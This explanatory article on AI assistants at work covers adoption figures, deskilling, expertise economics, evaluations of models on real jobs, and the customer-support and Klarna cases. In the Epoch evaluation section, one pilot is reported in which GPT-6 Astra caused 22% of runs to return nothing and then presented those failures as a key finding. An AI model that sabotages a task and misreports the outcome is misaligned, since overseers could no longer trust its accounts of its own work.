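# Do AI assistants complement or replace skilled professionals? Skills, jobs and the ethics of learning platforms at work

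## AI assistants at work and the three questions they raise

An AI assistant is software that answers questions, suggests actions or drafts work for someone doing a job. Most run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Employers give them to lawyers, programmers, doctors and customer-support staff, and many also use AI to train people on the job. Researchers disagree about how assistants affect staff. An assistant may make professionals more valuable to their employer, it may do so much of the work that the employer needs fewer of them, or they may keep their jobs while their skills weaken. There is a separate dispute about what employers owe their staff when software teaches them, scores them or learns from records of their work.

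AI use at work is widespread in the United States, but most people use it lightly. The polling company Gallup found that in August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI at work daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use reached 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and no other industry passed 17%. In November, Kemp (2026) reported for Gallup in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, though most of them notice no change in mental effort.

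Surveys of businesses give lower figures. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported on December 4 that 25.0% of establishments had used it and 28.2% expected to within six months. In early May the rate was 19.8%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Part of the gap between the two kinds of survey arises because large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, put use last winter at 18% of firms, but at 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

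Older Census figures on AI use are hard to compare with newer ones. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", and it then widened the question to any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted a rise among firms with 250 or more employees from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026. The new wording surely explains a good part of that jump.

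### A working day

Suppose a first-year lawyer at a commercial firm has a supply contract to review. At nine she asks the assistant what cap on liability the firm normally accepts for this client, a question she would once have asked a colleague. It replies with a paragraph that links to two earlier contracts and an internal guidance note. At ten she asks it to draft a letter to the other side, gets the draft within a minute and spends half an hour changing it. After lunch the supervising partner strikes out a paragraph because the guidance note behind it is out of date. The partner adds that this client never fights about the cap anyway, only about the notice period. At four she opens the firm's training program, which shows her a clause with several planted mistakes, marks her answer, explains what she missed and adds the score to her file. The assistant's log holds the draft, her changes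 and the partner's correction.

Lawyers who write about such days disagree about whether to welcome them. In *I thought AI would take my legal job*, an account in a Canadian legal magazine, junior associate Feng (2026) describes ending up with a better job. In *The training crisis* (2026), from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins argue that AI takes over precisely the work through which junior lawyers have learned their trade. Both can be right, because the search at nine and the draft at ten were chores that also served as practice.

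### How an assistant finds company documents

The language model itself contains nothing about the firm's liability caps, because its training text did not include the firm's files. Engineers get round this by having the software search first and write second, a method they call retrieval-augmented generation. It goes like this:

1. The company connects the software to its wikis, manuals, policies and past work, and the software builds a searchable index of them.
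2. When the lawyer types a question, the software looks for the passages that match it best, leaving out anything she has no permission to open.
3. The software puts those passages and her question together into one longer prompt, with an instruction to answer from the passages.
4. The language model writes an answer to that prompt, with references to the documents.
5. The software runs security and privacy checks and displays the answer, and the lawyer decides what to do with it.

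Microsoft describes much the same sequence for its Copilot assistant, and its help page *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* uses the word "grounding" for tying an answer to real documents. *EvidenT* (2026) reports a one-month pilot of such a system with 55 staff in support, operations, compliance and product management. The staff asked about 4,000 questions, or three or four per person per working day, on topics such as troubleshooting procedures and internal policy.

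The answer can be no better than the documents it draws on. In the lawyer's case, the search returned an outdated note, and the model turned it into a fluent paragraph with a working link to the wrong rule. She can use the link to see where the statement came from, but she has to know already, or ask someone, whether the rule still holds.

The partner's remark about the notice period, by contrast, was not in any document. Economists distinguish codified knowledge, which people have written down in rules and texts, from tacit knowledge, which people gain by experience and find hard to state. A retrieval system can reach only codified knowledge. But the boundary moves, because companies now have a reason to write more down. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes how Yahoo, with about 2,000 engineers, took more than two decades of know-how from code repositories, internal wikis and informal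 channels and rewrote it as 87 modules for AI coding assistants. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies, found that some organisations go further and use AI to predict what their in-house experts would say, based on what those experts had produced before.

### Three outcomes that can move apart

Much confusion about AI at work comes from treating assisted performance, unaided skill and employment as the same thing. Assisted performance is the quality or speed of a person's work with an AI tool, and unaided skill is what the same person can do without it. Employment is how many people have the job.

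A hypothetical firm has ten junior lawyers, who each review 20 contracts a week and catch 80% of the faulty clauses. With an AI assistant, each reviews 30 and catches 90%, so their assisted performance improves in both speed and accuracy. A year later the assistant fails for a day, and the same lawyers catch only 70% on their own, so their unaided skill has declined. Employment could fall or rise. With the assistant, the firm needs seven lawyers if clients still send 200 contracts a week, but twelve if lower fees bring in 360.

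A technology complements workers when it raises the value of their labour, so that employers want more of it or pay more for it. It substitutes for workers when it does their tasks instead, so that employers want less of their labour. The invented assistant is a substitute at 200 contracts and a complement at 360, although the software is identical. The outcome depends on demand for the work and on what remains for people to do. Exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, is the same in both cases, so no one can tell from a high exposure score alone whether jobs will be lost.

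"Complementary" also describes a way of using AI assistants. In complementary use, a person works through a task with AI's help, as when a lawyer asks the assistant to find weaknesses in a letter she wrote. In automation use, the person hands the task to AI to finish, as when the lawyer asks for a finished letter and sends it. Neither kind of use determines what happens to employment.

The fall from 80% to 70% is deskilling, the loss of an existing skill through lack of use. A recruit who joined after the assistant arrived may never reach 80% alone. This is never-skilling, in which a beginner fails to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, cite a second-year medical resident whose AI-written note was flawless but who struggled to explain its reasoning. An experienced lawyer who has grown rusty can recover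 the skill through practice, but the recruit has to learn it for the first time and may not notice that it is missing. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds the risk of mis-skilling, in which a person learns a faulty skill by absorbing the tool's errors.

These losses come from an ordinary habit called cognitive offloading, which in writing about AI now commonly means passing mental work to an outside aid instead of doing it oneself. The psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), studied a narrower form, the use of physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, as when someone sets a phone reminder for an appointment. Offloading is often sensible, since nobody needs to remember every liability cap. It becomes a problem when people pass on the work that maintains a skill they will need.

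Employers can easily miss this. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates the immediate output of a task, *Y*, from a person's unaided capability before and after a period of AI use, *K*₀ and *K*₁. The quantity of interest for skill is the change,

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀,

and no amount of data on *Y* reveals it. Usage logs and output figures cover millions of tasks, nearly all with the tool on. To learn Δ*K* somebody has to take the tool away and test people, preferably after a delay and on problems they have not seen. Few employers do so. Surveys are no substitute either: according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% of physicians in one US survey worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, which is a measure of worry.

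### Two kinds of self-learning platform

People use the phrase "self-learning platform" for two very different things. One is a teaching platform, which workers use to train themselves, often with automatic exercises, feedback and scores. The lawyer's four o'clock exercise is an example. The other is a worker-trained system, which improves by learning from the recorded work of staff. The assistant becomes a worker-trained system if the firm feeds the lawyer's edits and the partner's corrections back into it to improve next month's drafts.

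A teaching platform raises questions about judgement and fairness. Good feedback needs detailed records, and Fan notes that dedicated tutoring platforms log every step of a learner's problem-solving. An employer can use the same log to see exactly what each employee gets wrong. Practice works best when people can fail safely, and a lawyer who suspects that her scores will count at promotion has good reason to choose easy exercises or get help with the hard ones. It also matters to her whether the scores are accurate, whether she can contest them, and whether the practice makes her better at her job.

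When an AI system learns from workers, the questions are whether they consented and who gains. Staff may not know that the firm is recording their work for this purpose, or may know and feel unable to refuse. The recordings can capture tacit knowledge that only the workers had and that gave them some bargaining power. The employer may use that knowledge to build a tool that helps them or one that replaces them, and they usually cannot tell which when their work is recorded. A salary for reviewing contracts does not obviously cover the right to use those reviews to build a system that does the same job.

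One product can do both jobs, which many firms will find convenient. But if an employee agrees to have her mistakes recorded so that she can learn from them, that does not mean she has agreed to the record being used as training material or as evidence in redundancy decisions.

### Reading the evidence

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the assistant. The two groups are therefore alike, on average, in talent, experience and enthusiasm, so any later difference between them comes from either the assistant or chance, and chance matters less as the groups grow. Trials are the best evidence on assisted performance and unaided skill. However, most are short, and they provide little evidence about employment because firms do not base their hiring plans on an experiment lasting a few weeks.

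An observational study compares people or firms that already differ in their use of AI, or follows the same ones before and after they adopt it. It can cover whole industries over years. Its weakness is that adopters differ in other ways. A company that buys AI tools, for example, may have been cutting junior posts anyway. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they can measure. Fan points out that trials can have the same problem. If a lottery decides who has the assistant but participants choose how to use it, those who ask for explanations may learn more than those who ask for answers because they were keener learners to begin with.

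Studies that use different tests often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. The calculation divides the difference between the two groups' average scores by the SD:

effect = (average with AI − average without AI) / SD.

Suppose test scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and an SD of 10. An effect of 0.3 SD is then three points, enough to lift a person from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. An effect of 0.8 SD would lift the same person to about the 79th. Three points is a larger effect in SD units among specialists who all score between 65 and 75 than in a mixed group, because the specialists' scores vary less.

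## Why automating part of a job can raise or lower the value of the rest

Software seldom automates all the tasks in a job at once. Whether the people who do the rest gain or lose may depend on which tasks it automates.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson compare two American office jobs that computers transformed. In 1980, accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Inventory clerks checked stock, kept records and computed prices. Both did a lot of routine work that programmers could automate, so a simple exposure score would have predicted similar futures for both.

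Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical pay, adjusted for inflation, rose 39%, from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell 13%, from $14.30 to $12.43. Inventory clerks were better paid than accounting clerks in 1980, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned nearly 50% more.

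Autor and Thompson explain the difference by expertise, meaning the ability to do a specific task that requires training. They assume that a worker can do every task at or below her own level of expertise and none above it. They also assume that everyone in an occupation has to do all of its tasks. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, which left clerks to deal with discrepancies and other problems, which had always been the hard part of the job. In stockrooms, scanners and inventory systems took over the tracking and pricing that had required training. Most of what remained was counting and stocking, which almost any adult can do, so employers could hire from a much larger pool and no longer had to pay for scarce knowledge.

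On this account, removing the easy tasks makes a job more expert, better paid and harder to enter. Removing the expert tasks makes it lower paid and easier to enter, and more people do it.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that losing easy tasks shrinks an occupation. A clerk who could reconcile accounts before the software arrived can still do so afterwards. Autor and Thompson reply in *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay for general readers, that the harder mix of work pushes out less expert staff. A simpler explanation is that each clerk got through more work and customers did not want enough extra bookkeeping to keep all the clerks employed. Autor and Thompson accept in a footnote that this is plausible, but they exclude it from their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to price. The rise in inventory clerks also has another possible explanation, because online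 retailers were building warehouses in the same period.

Their broader evidence covers 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared two official catalogues of job tasks, compiled four decades apart, to identify which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. They then rated the expertise of each task by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18% and its employment tended to fall. Occupations that gained tasks, by contrast, tended to grow in both pay and employment. Rare words are a rough guide to difficulty, and the study is observational, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation simply lowers demand for the workers exposed to it.

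The same task can be a chore in one job and a core skill in another, as proofreading is for a professor and an editorial assistant. Autor and Thompson expect AI coding tools to raise the pay of senior software engineers, who regard boilerplate code as a distraction, and to lower the pay of juniors, whose main contribution was writing code that worked. They think junior employment could still rise as people with weaker technical skills enter the field, which researchers can test using payroll records. They also suggest that AI diagnosis could lower doctors' wages and raise those of nurse practitioners, if regulators let nurse practitioners take on the work.

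### Pro-worker AI

Some economists want developers to aim for tools that make workers more valuable. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Of the five types of technology they describe, only the task-creating type clearly meets this definition.

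| Type of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks faster | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Uncertain, because higher output can lower the price |
| Capital-augmenting: an existing machine improves | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Automating: a machine takes over a task | A robot that installs cable | Falls |
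| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers can do tasks that others used to do | A blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents |
| Task-creating: new work appears that needs new expertise | Ethernet, fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Rises |

Their main example is an airline that wants cheaper and more reliable aircraft maintenance. It could buy a system of helmet cameras and sensors that directs an untrained person through each repair. It would then have no reason to keep paying certified mechanics, whose median pay was $79,000 in 2024. Or it could buy an assistant that analyses a mechanic's photographs and diagnostic data, suggests tests and completes the paperwork. Mechanics could then handle rarer faults, but novices would start competing for work that only veterans used to do. A third tool might train aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, which would threaten very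 few people's jobs because hardly anyone does that work yet.

Accounting software is a form of automation, which the table marks as bad for expertise, yet accounting clerks' pay rose. Acemoglu and colleagues handle such cases by separating automation that only saves labour from automation that turns expertise into a cheap commodity. For example, Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which helped them write more efficiently. But they resisted AI, including through a long strike in 2023, because it threatened the storytelling that studios pay them for.

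Gans, an economist, complains in *WTF is pro worker AI* that he cannot tell from the paper what pro-worker AI is, although he shares the wish for more equal outcomes. The definition is hard to apply in practice because whether a tool raises the value of expertise depends on how employers deploy it and how much more customers buy, and a developer knows neither in advance.

### What demand does to the number of jobs

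Suppose an AI tool halves the labour needed for each case that a profession handles, whether the case is a contract, a tax return or a scan, and that the price halves with it. The response of buyers depends on the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, which measures how strongly the quantity they buy reacts to price. If the elasticity is constant, halving the price multiplies the number of cases by 2^*ε*. Employment, as a multiple of its old level, is then

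employment = 0.5 × 2^*ε*.

Employment falls by 29% at an elasticity of 0.5, stays the same at 1, and rises by 41% at 1.5. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), likewise notes that lower prices can increase employment if consumers respond by buying much more.

The example generously assumes that the price halves, which requires labour to be essentially the only cost, the tool to be nearly free, and firms to pass on the whole saving. If wages are half the cost of a case and the other costs do not change, the price falls by only a quarter, and the elasticity would have to be about 2.4 to keep employment unchanged. The example also holds wages, hours and quality fixed and applies a single elasticity to a very large price cut. Demand for many services must flatten out at some point, since most people need only one tax return a year at any price. The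 example also treats all labour as alike, but the people who do the remaining work may not be the same people who used to do all of it.

The same reasoning applies to larger cuts. If labour per case falls to a fraction *r* of its old level and the price falls in proportion, employment becomes *r*^(1 − *ε*) times what it was. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 90% cut in labour per case would roughly triple employment. This example shows how much can depend on the last tenth of the work, though it is not a realistic forecast for any profession. If AI does that tenth too, cases require no labour and employment falls to zero, however strongly buyers respond to the lower price.

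### When AI can do the whole job

Economists call a task a bottleneck if production needs it and machines cannot do it. As long as human work is a bottleneck, better machines make that work more valuable. But people who expect AI to replace professionals argue that it will eventually do the last tenth of the job too.

Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, gives the formal version. It turns on a question: if everybody stayed at home today, would the economy miss them? With one group of workers, output before the change is

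*Y* = *Q*^(1 − *α*) × *L*^*α*,

where *Q* is computing power, *L* is human labour and *α* is the weight of the tasks that only people can do. An extra worker adds *αY*/*L* to output. If computing power grows until output is ten times as large, and the number of workers stays the same, each worker's contribution also becomes ten times as large.

Once computers can do every task, output becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *κL*),

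where *κ* is the computing power it takes to do one worker's job and *A* is output per unit of computing power. An extra worker now adds *Aκ*, no matter how big the economy gets. There is still plenty of work for people, but it hardly matters whether they do it. Their labour is worth only what it would cost to run a machine in their place, and as computing power grows, their share of total income shrinks towards nothing.

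Partial automation, even on a large scale, has much weaker effects in some models. Autor cites a calculation by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who assume that different kinds of work are poor substitutes for one another. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, and in their main example an infinite improvement in producing it would raise GDP by only about 2%, because the rest of the economy would still limit output. By the same formula, an infinite improvement in tasks that account for half of all costs would only double GDP. Other economists get explosive growth by letting AI speed up research into better software and chips, but Autor notes that they assume there are no bottlenecks within each sector.

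Researchers can more easily test how close AI is to doing professional work alone. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), used 1,320 tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created from their own work in 44 occupations. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts compared unlabelled work from a model and a professional. They rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

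That does not mean AI could have done nearly half of those jobs, because every task came with full instructions and the necessary files, and models did worse with less context. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out work that required extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so some wins and losses were matters of taste. On the other hand, all the models compared date from 2025 or earlier, and several generations have followed.

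The research group Epoch AI has tested AI on something closer to a whole job, using its own work. In an early attempt, described in *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho picked three difficult tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get AI agents to do it unaided. The agents failed at all three, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

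Epoch graded the models by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That counts as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited other models' output to so little text that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

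In November, Hong (2026) published a new round of evaluations in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Making a simple chart is one of the easier parts of a researcher's job, so this looks like the accounting clerk's experience so far. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as AI reaches human quality in them.

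Both AI companies and some of their critics forecast large job losses. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that in May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that many entry-level jobs could disappear and that unemployment could rise quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI will probably automate many core roles in customer service, translation, coding and medical diagnosis. One reason is that AI learns from examples, so it can take on work for which nobody can write down the rules. The other is that leading firms see more profit in automating expertise than in extending it.

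Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that AI will do most expert work without experts. They argue that a tool that works alone has to be nearly flawless, but a stethoscope is useful despite its limits because the doctor supplies the rest. That argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable. Autor and Thompson point to chess and Go, where teams of people and computers briefly outperformed either alone, until computers improved enough to make the human partners unnecessary. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

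They also note that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940, but acknowledge that new work usually benefits different people from those who lost the old work. This precedent may not apply to AI, because most of those specialities arose alongside machines that could not learn the new work themselves.

### Keeping the job and losing the skill

Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers break up skilled work to buy it more cheaply, an idea he took from the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. Suppose a job takes eight hours, of which two need a craftsman at $60 an hour and six need only a labourer at $20. The labour costs $480 if the craftsman does everything, but $240 if the employer divides the work. Braverman argued that managers also take over the planning, so workers who used to decide how to do a job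 now follow instructions.

This can happen without anyone losing a job. The airline's helmet system would be a clear modern case, because the person wearing it supplies little more than eyes and hands. Braverman saw this as the general tendency of work under capitalism, but the history of the two clerks suggests it is one possibility among several. His account describes the stockroom well, whereas work in the accounting office became more skilled.

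Automating part of a job can unintentionally erode the skills needed for the rest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals with people who supervise automated systems such as industrial plants. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over is difficult, and operators who no longer run the plant by hand lose the manual skill and working knowledge they need to do it. People are also bad at watching closely when almost nothing happens. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learned from manual work, but their successors have no such experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

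Unlike Braverman's workers, who need less skill than before and earn less as a result, Bainbridge's operators still need their skills, perhaps more than ever, but no longer get the practice that maintains them. A professional who checks an assistant's drafts is more like the operators, although she sees far more of the work than they do. Researchers have since formally modelled this kind of skill loss. Autor and Thompson accept that AI may remove the tasks on which beginners learn, but they expect apprenticeships, residencies, simulators and new arrangements to fill the gap, provided experts remain valuable enough to justify the cost.

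*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in a journal in 2026, provides early evidence on how well professionals supervise a language model. It reports a 2023 randomised trial with 758 staff of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to using it. GPT-4 was the strongest model available at the time.

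About half of the consultants, 385 people, did up to 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe. The researchers had chosen these tasks because GPT-4 could do them well. On average, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Graders also scored their answers about 32% higher. Consultants who had done worse on a preliminary task gained the most.

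The other 373 had to advise a chief executive on which brand had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet appeared to contain everything needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but both did clearly worse than the consultants without AI.

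The researchers picked this single task because GPT-4 would struggle with it, so the trial cannot show how often such cases come up in a consultant's normal week. Newer models may well solve it. The trial also did not measure deskilling. The consultants with GPT-4 spent about half an hour on the case, too little time to lose a skill, and the control group's results suggest that most of them could have solved it unaided. They relied on the tool when they should have checked it. Graders who did not know the right answer rated the AI-assisted recommendations as clearer and more persuasive, even when they were wrong, so a manager reading them would have had little warning.

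## Customer-support agents: from suggested replies to automated service

Customer-support agents, unlike the consultants in the GPT-4 trial, have worked with AI assistants for months at a time, and their employers record nearly everything they type. Some companies also let software answer customers directly, so researchers can study both how AI affects skill and whether it replaces workers in the same occupation.

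*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study, followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, some for the company and others for outsourcing firms. A chat took about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. Half of the chats concerned payroll, taxes or account access, but a customer might also ask how to deduct child support from an employee's wages.

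### A tool trained on the best agents' chats

The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The software firm that supplied it built and ran it as follows:

1. It collected past chats, along with data on whether the agent had solved the problem and how long that took.
2. It trained GPT-3 further on those chats and gave extra weight to the ones by top performers.
3. It trained the model again to favour replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right documentation, and to avoid unprofessional language.
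4. During a live chat, the software showed the agent suggested replies and links to internal documents. The agent could use, change or ignore them, and the customer saw only what the agent sent.

This tool learned from examples of good work, so it could pick up some tacit knowledge that a retrieval system could not. For example, the best agents ask more questions before they offer a solution, which keeps them from solving the wrong problem. Managers had found such habits hard to teach. They reviewed a few chats a week with each agent and often said only that the agent was too slow.

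### How the researchers measured the effect

The company ran a small randomised pilot in August 2020, but the researchers had no information on its control group. Their main evidence is observational and comes from the company's gradual rollout of the tool. Two trainers ran all the three-hour introductory sessions, so only a few agents could start each week, and managers tried to send members of the same team to different sessions. The share of a typical team with the assistant rose from about 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021.

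Colleagues doing the same job in the same office therefore got the tool at different times, which allowed a comparison that economists call difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among agents who got the tool) − (change over the same months among agents without it).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents with their own earlier records, allowed for months of experience, and found that the assistant raised output by 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%. The unadjusted gap was larger. Agents with the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour, nearly 50% more than the 1.7 solved by agents who never had it, but the first group had already been solving 2.0 an hour before the tool arrived.

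Managers chose which agents got the tool first, and they may have favoured those who were about to improve anyway. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis using the date when the tool first reached an agent's team, which depended less on which individuals managers picked. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 problems an hour, so the managers' choices probably do not explain the result.

Nearly all of the gain was in speed. The average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed. The averages hide large differences between agents:

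| Agents | Problems solved per hour | Quality of service |
|---|---|---|
| Least skilled fifth | Up 0.5, or 36% | Improved |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change | Slightly worse |
| Less than a month in the job | Up 0.7 | Improved |
| More than a year in the job | No change | Slightly worse |

Agents who had used the assistant for their first two months did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. (The first draft of the study, from April 2023, put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novices at 34%.)

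A later randomised experiment on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), found a similar pattern. Agents received suggested diagnoses and solutions that they could adopt, change or ignore. Customer ratings rose most for agents who had started in the lowest fifth and fell for those who had started in the highest. This makes it less likely that the pattern in the first study came from how its agents were selected or from the peculiarities of one company.

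The assistant was also most useful where it could supply information that the agent lacked. Chats about moderately rare topics became 14% shorter. Chats about the most common topics became only about 10% shorter, because even new agents know how to handle requests such as password resets. The reduction was 11% for the rarest topics, probably because the model had few past chats to learn from.

### What happened when the tool failed

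These results measure how agents perform while using the assistant. An agent who solves more problems with it may have learned from it or may be copying its suggestions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, reviewing controlled experiments on simple tasks, warn that novices' gains may reflect "passive pasting", in which people submit AI output unchanged.

The support tool occasionally broke down for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it during a load test. The share of chats without a suggestion, normally 30% to 40%, rose to almost 100% that morning. Agents kept answering customers during these outages, so the researchers could see how people who were used to the assistant worked without it.

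During large outages, when agents had to work without the assistant, they still finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. Agents who had started using it a month before an outage were barely faster, while those who had started three months before were clearly faster.

Copying alone would not produce this pattern, because agents who had only pasted suggestions should have fallen back to their old speed during outages. The improvement was concentrated among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Those who had mostly ignored them gained months of experience too, but were no faster during outages than before the tool arrived. This is evidence against the more serious rival explanation, that agents sped up through ordinary practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that the agents who followed the suggestions learned by trying unfamiliar replies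 and seeing how customers reacted. These agents may also have been keener to improve.

The size of the effect is uncertain. With the tool working, chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before, so the outage figures, taken literally, mean that agents worked faster without the assistant than with it. Outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. Customers who wrote in during outages may also have had easier problems.

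The researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, because they had no data on whether each chat solved the problem. A short chat can mean that the agent diagnosed the problem quickly or gave up. Outages lasted a few hours at most, so the agents had usually been working with the assistant until shortly before. The evidence on lasting skill is limited because nobody tested the agents after six months without it.

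The outages provide even less evidence about the two groups with the most at stake, the best agents and new recruits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided the outage results by how closely agents had followed suggestions, not by skill, so the best agents could have lost some ability without it showing in the average. Recruits who had the assistant from their first day had no earlier unaided work to compare against. The analysis is decent evidence that ordinary agents did not become helpless within a few months, and suggestive evidence that they learned something. It cannot rule out that experts lost skills or that beginners never developed them.

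### The agents who supplied the knowledge

The best agents gained the least from the tool, although they provided many of the examples that made it useful. They handled slightly more chats per hour, but each chat took as long as before. They also solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were a little less satisfied. They still followed more of the suggestions over time, at the same pace as everyone else, perhaps because accepting an adequate reply takes less effort than writing a better one.

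That could become a problem for the tool itself, because the supplier kept training it on top agents' chats. If those agents stop inventing good answers, later versions will have less to learn from. The researchers found no sign of this. Agents who joined late, and so started with a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as those who joined early. But the study covered a fairly stable product, and a shortage of original answers would do more harm at a company whose software changes often.

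The effect on pay is uncertain because the researchers had no wage data. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's income, and thought faster work might have increased those bonuses. They also said that companies commonly raise bonus targets when too many people reach them. Top agents who are no faster than before could therefore lose money as novices catch up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may need to reward people for the training data they produce. Meta's recording of its staff makes this issue more pressing.

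When agents used the assistant, customers wrote more politely, and requests to speak to a manager, previously made in about 6% of chats, fell by almost a quarter. Agents with less than six months in the job left at a rate about 40% lower with the assistant. That last figure is less reliable than the others, because the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

The study did not measure employment. By the researchers' rough calculation, the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. Whether it would want to cut hours depends on demand for support. People contact technical support only when they have a problem, which suggests that the number of problems is more or less fixed. But many customers give up because of long waits, and might ask for more help if it were quick and good.

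Few people would notice a 12% cut in staff. Industry estimates suggest that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year, so an average employer could make that cut in about ten weeks by not replacing those who go.

### Klarna's automated service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, had its AI answer customers directly. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing as much work as 700 full-time agents. According to Fortune (2024), the chatbot handled two-thirds of customer-service chats, and Klarna expected it to improve profit by $40 million.

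"The work of 700 agents" is an estimate converted from the number of chats the software handled. It does not mean that 700 people lost their jobs, and it depends heavily on how long a person would have taken over those chats. Suppose two-thirds of chats are simple and take an agent three minutes, while the rest take fifteen. Software that handles all the simple ones deals with 67% of chats but saves only 29% of the agents' time. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has said that customers often asked simple things, such as whether they had paid.

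In May 2025 Klarna changed course, at least in public. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that customers should always be able to reach a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. The company began testing an arrangement he called "Uber-type", in which people log in and work from home. He hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna used through outsourcing firms.

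Critics took this as an admission of failure. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the trade publication Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had focused on cutting costs and neglected its customers, who complained of generic answers to complicated questions. She also wondered whether the company had wanted to look efficient before its stock-market listing in September 2025. Klarna replied that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents. The complaints and Klarna's claim can both be true if the chatbot gets mostly easy questions. A fair comparison would require giving people and software the same questions.

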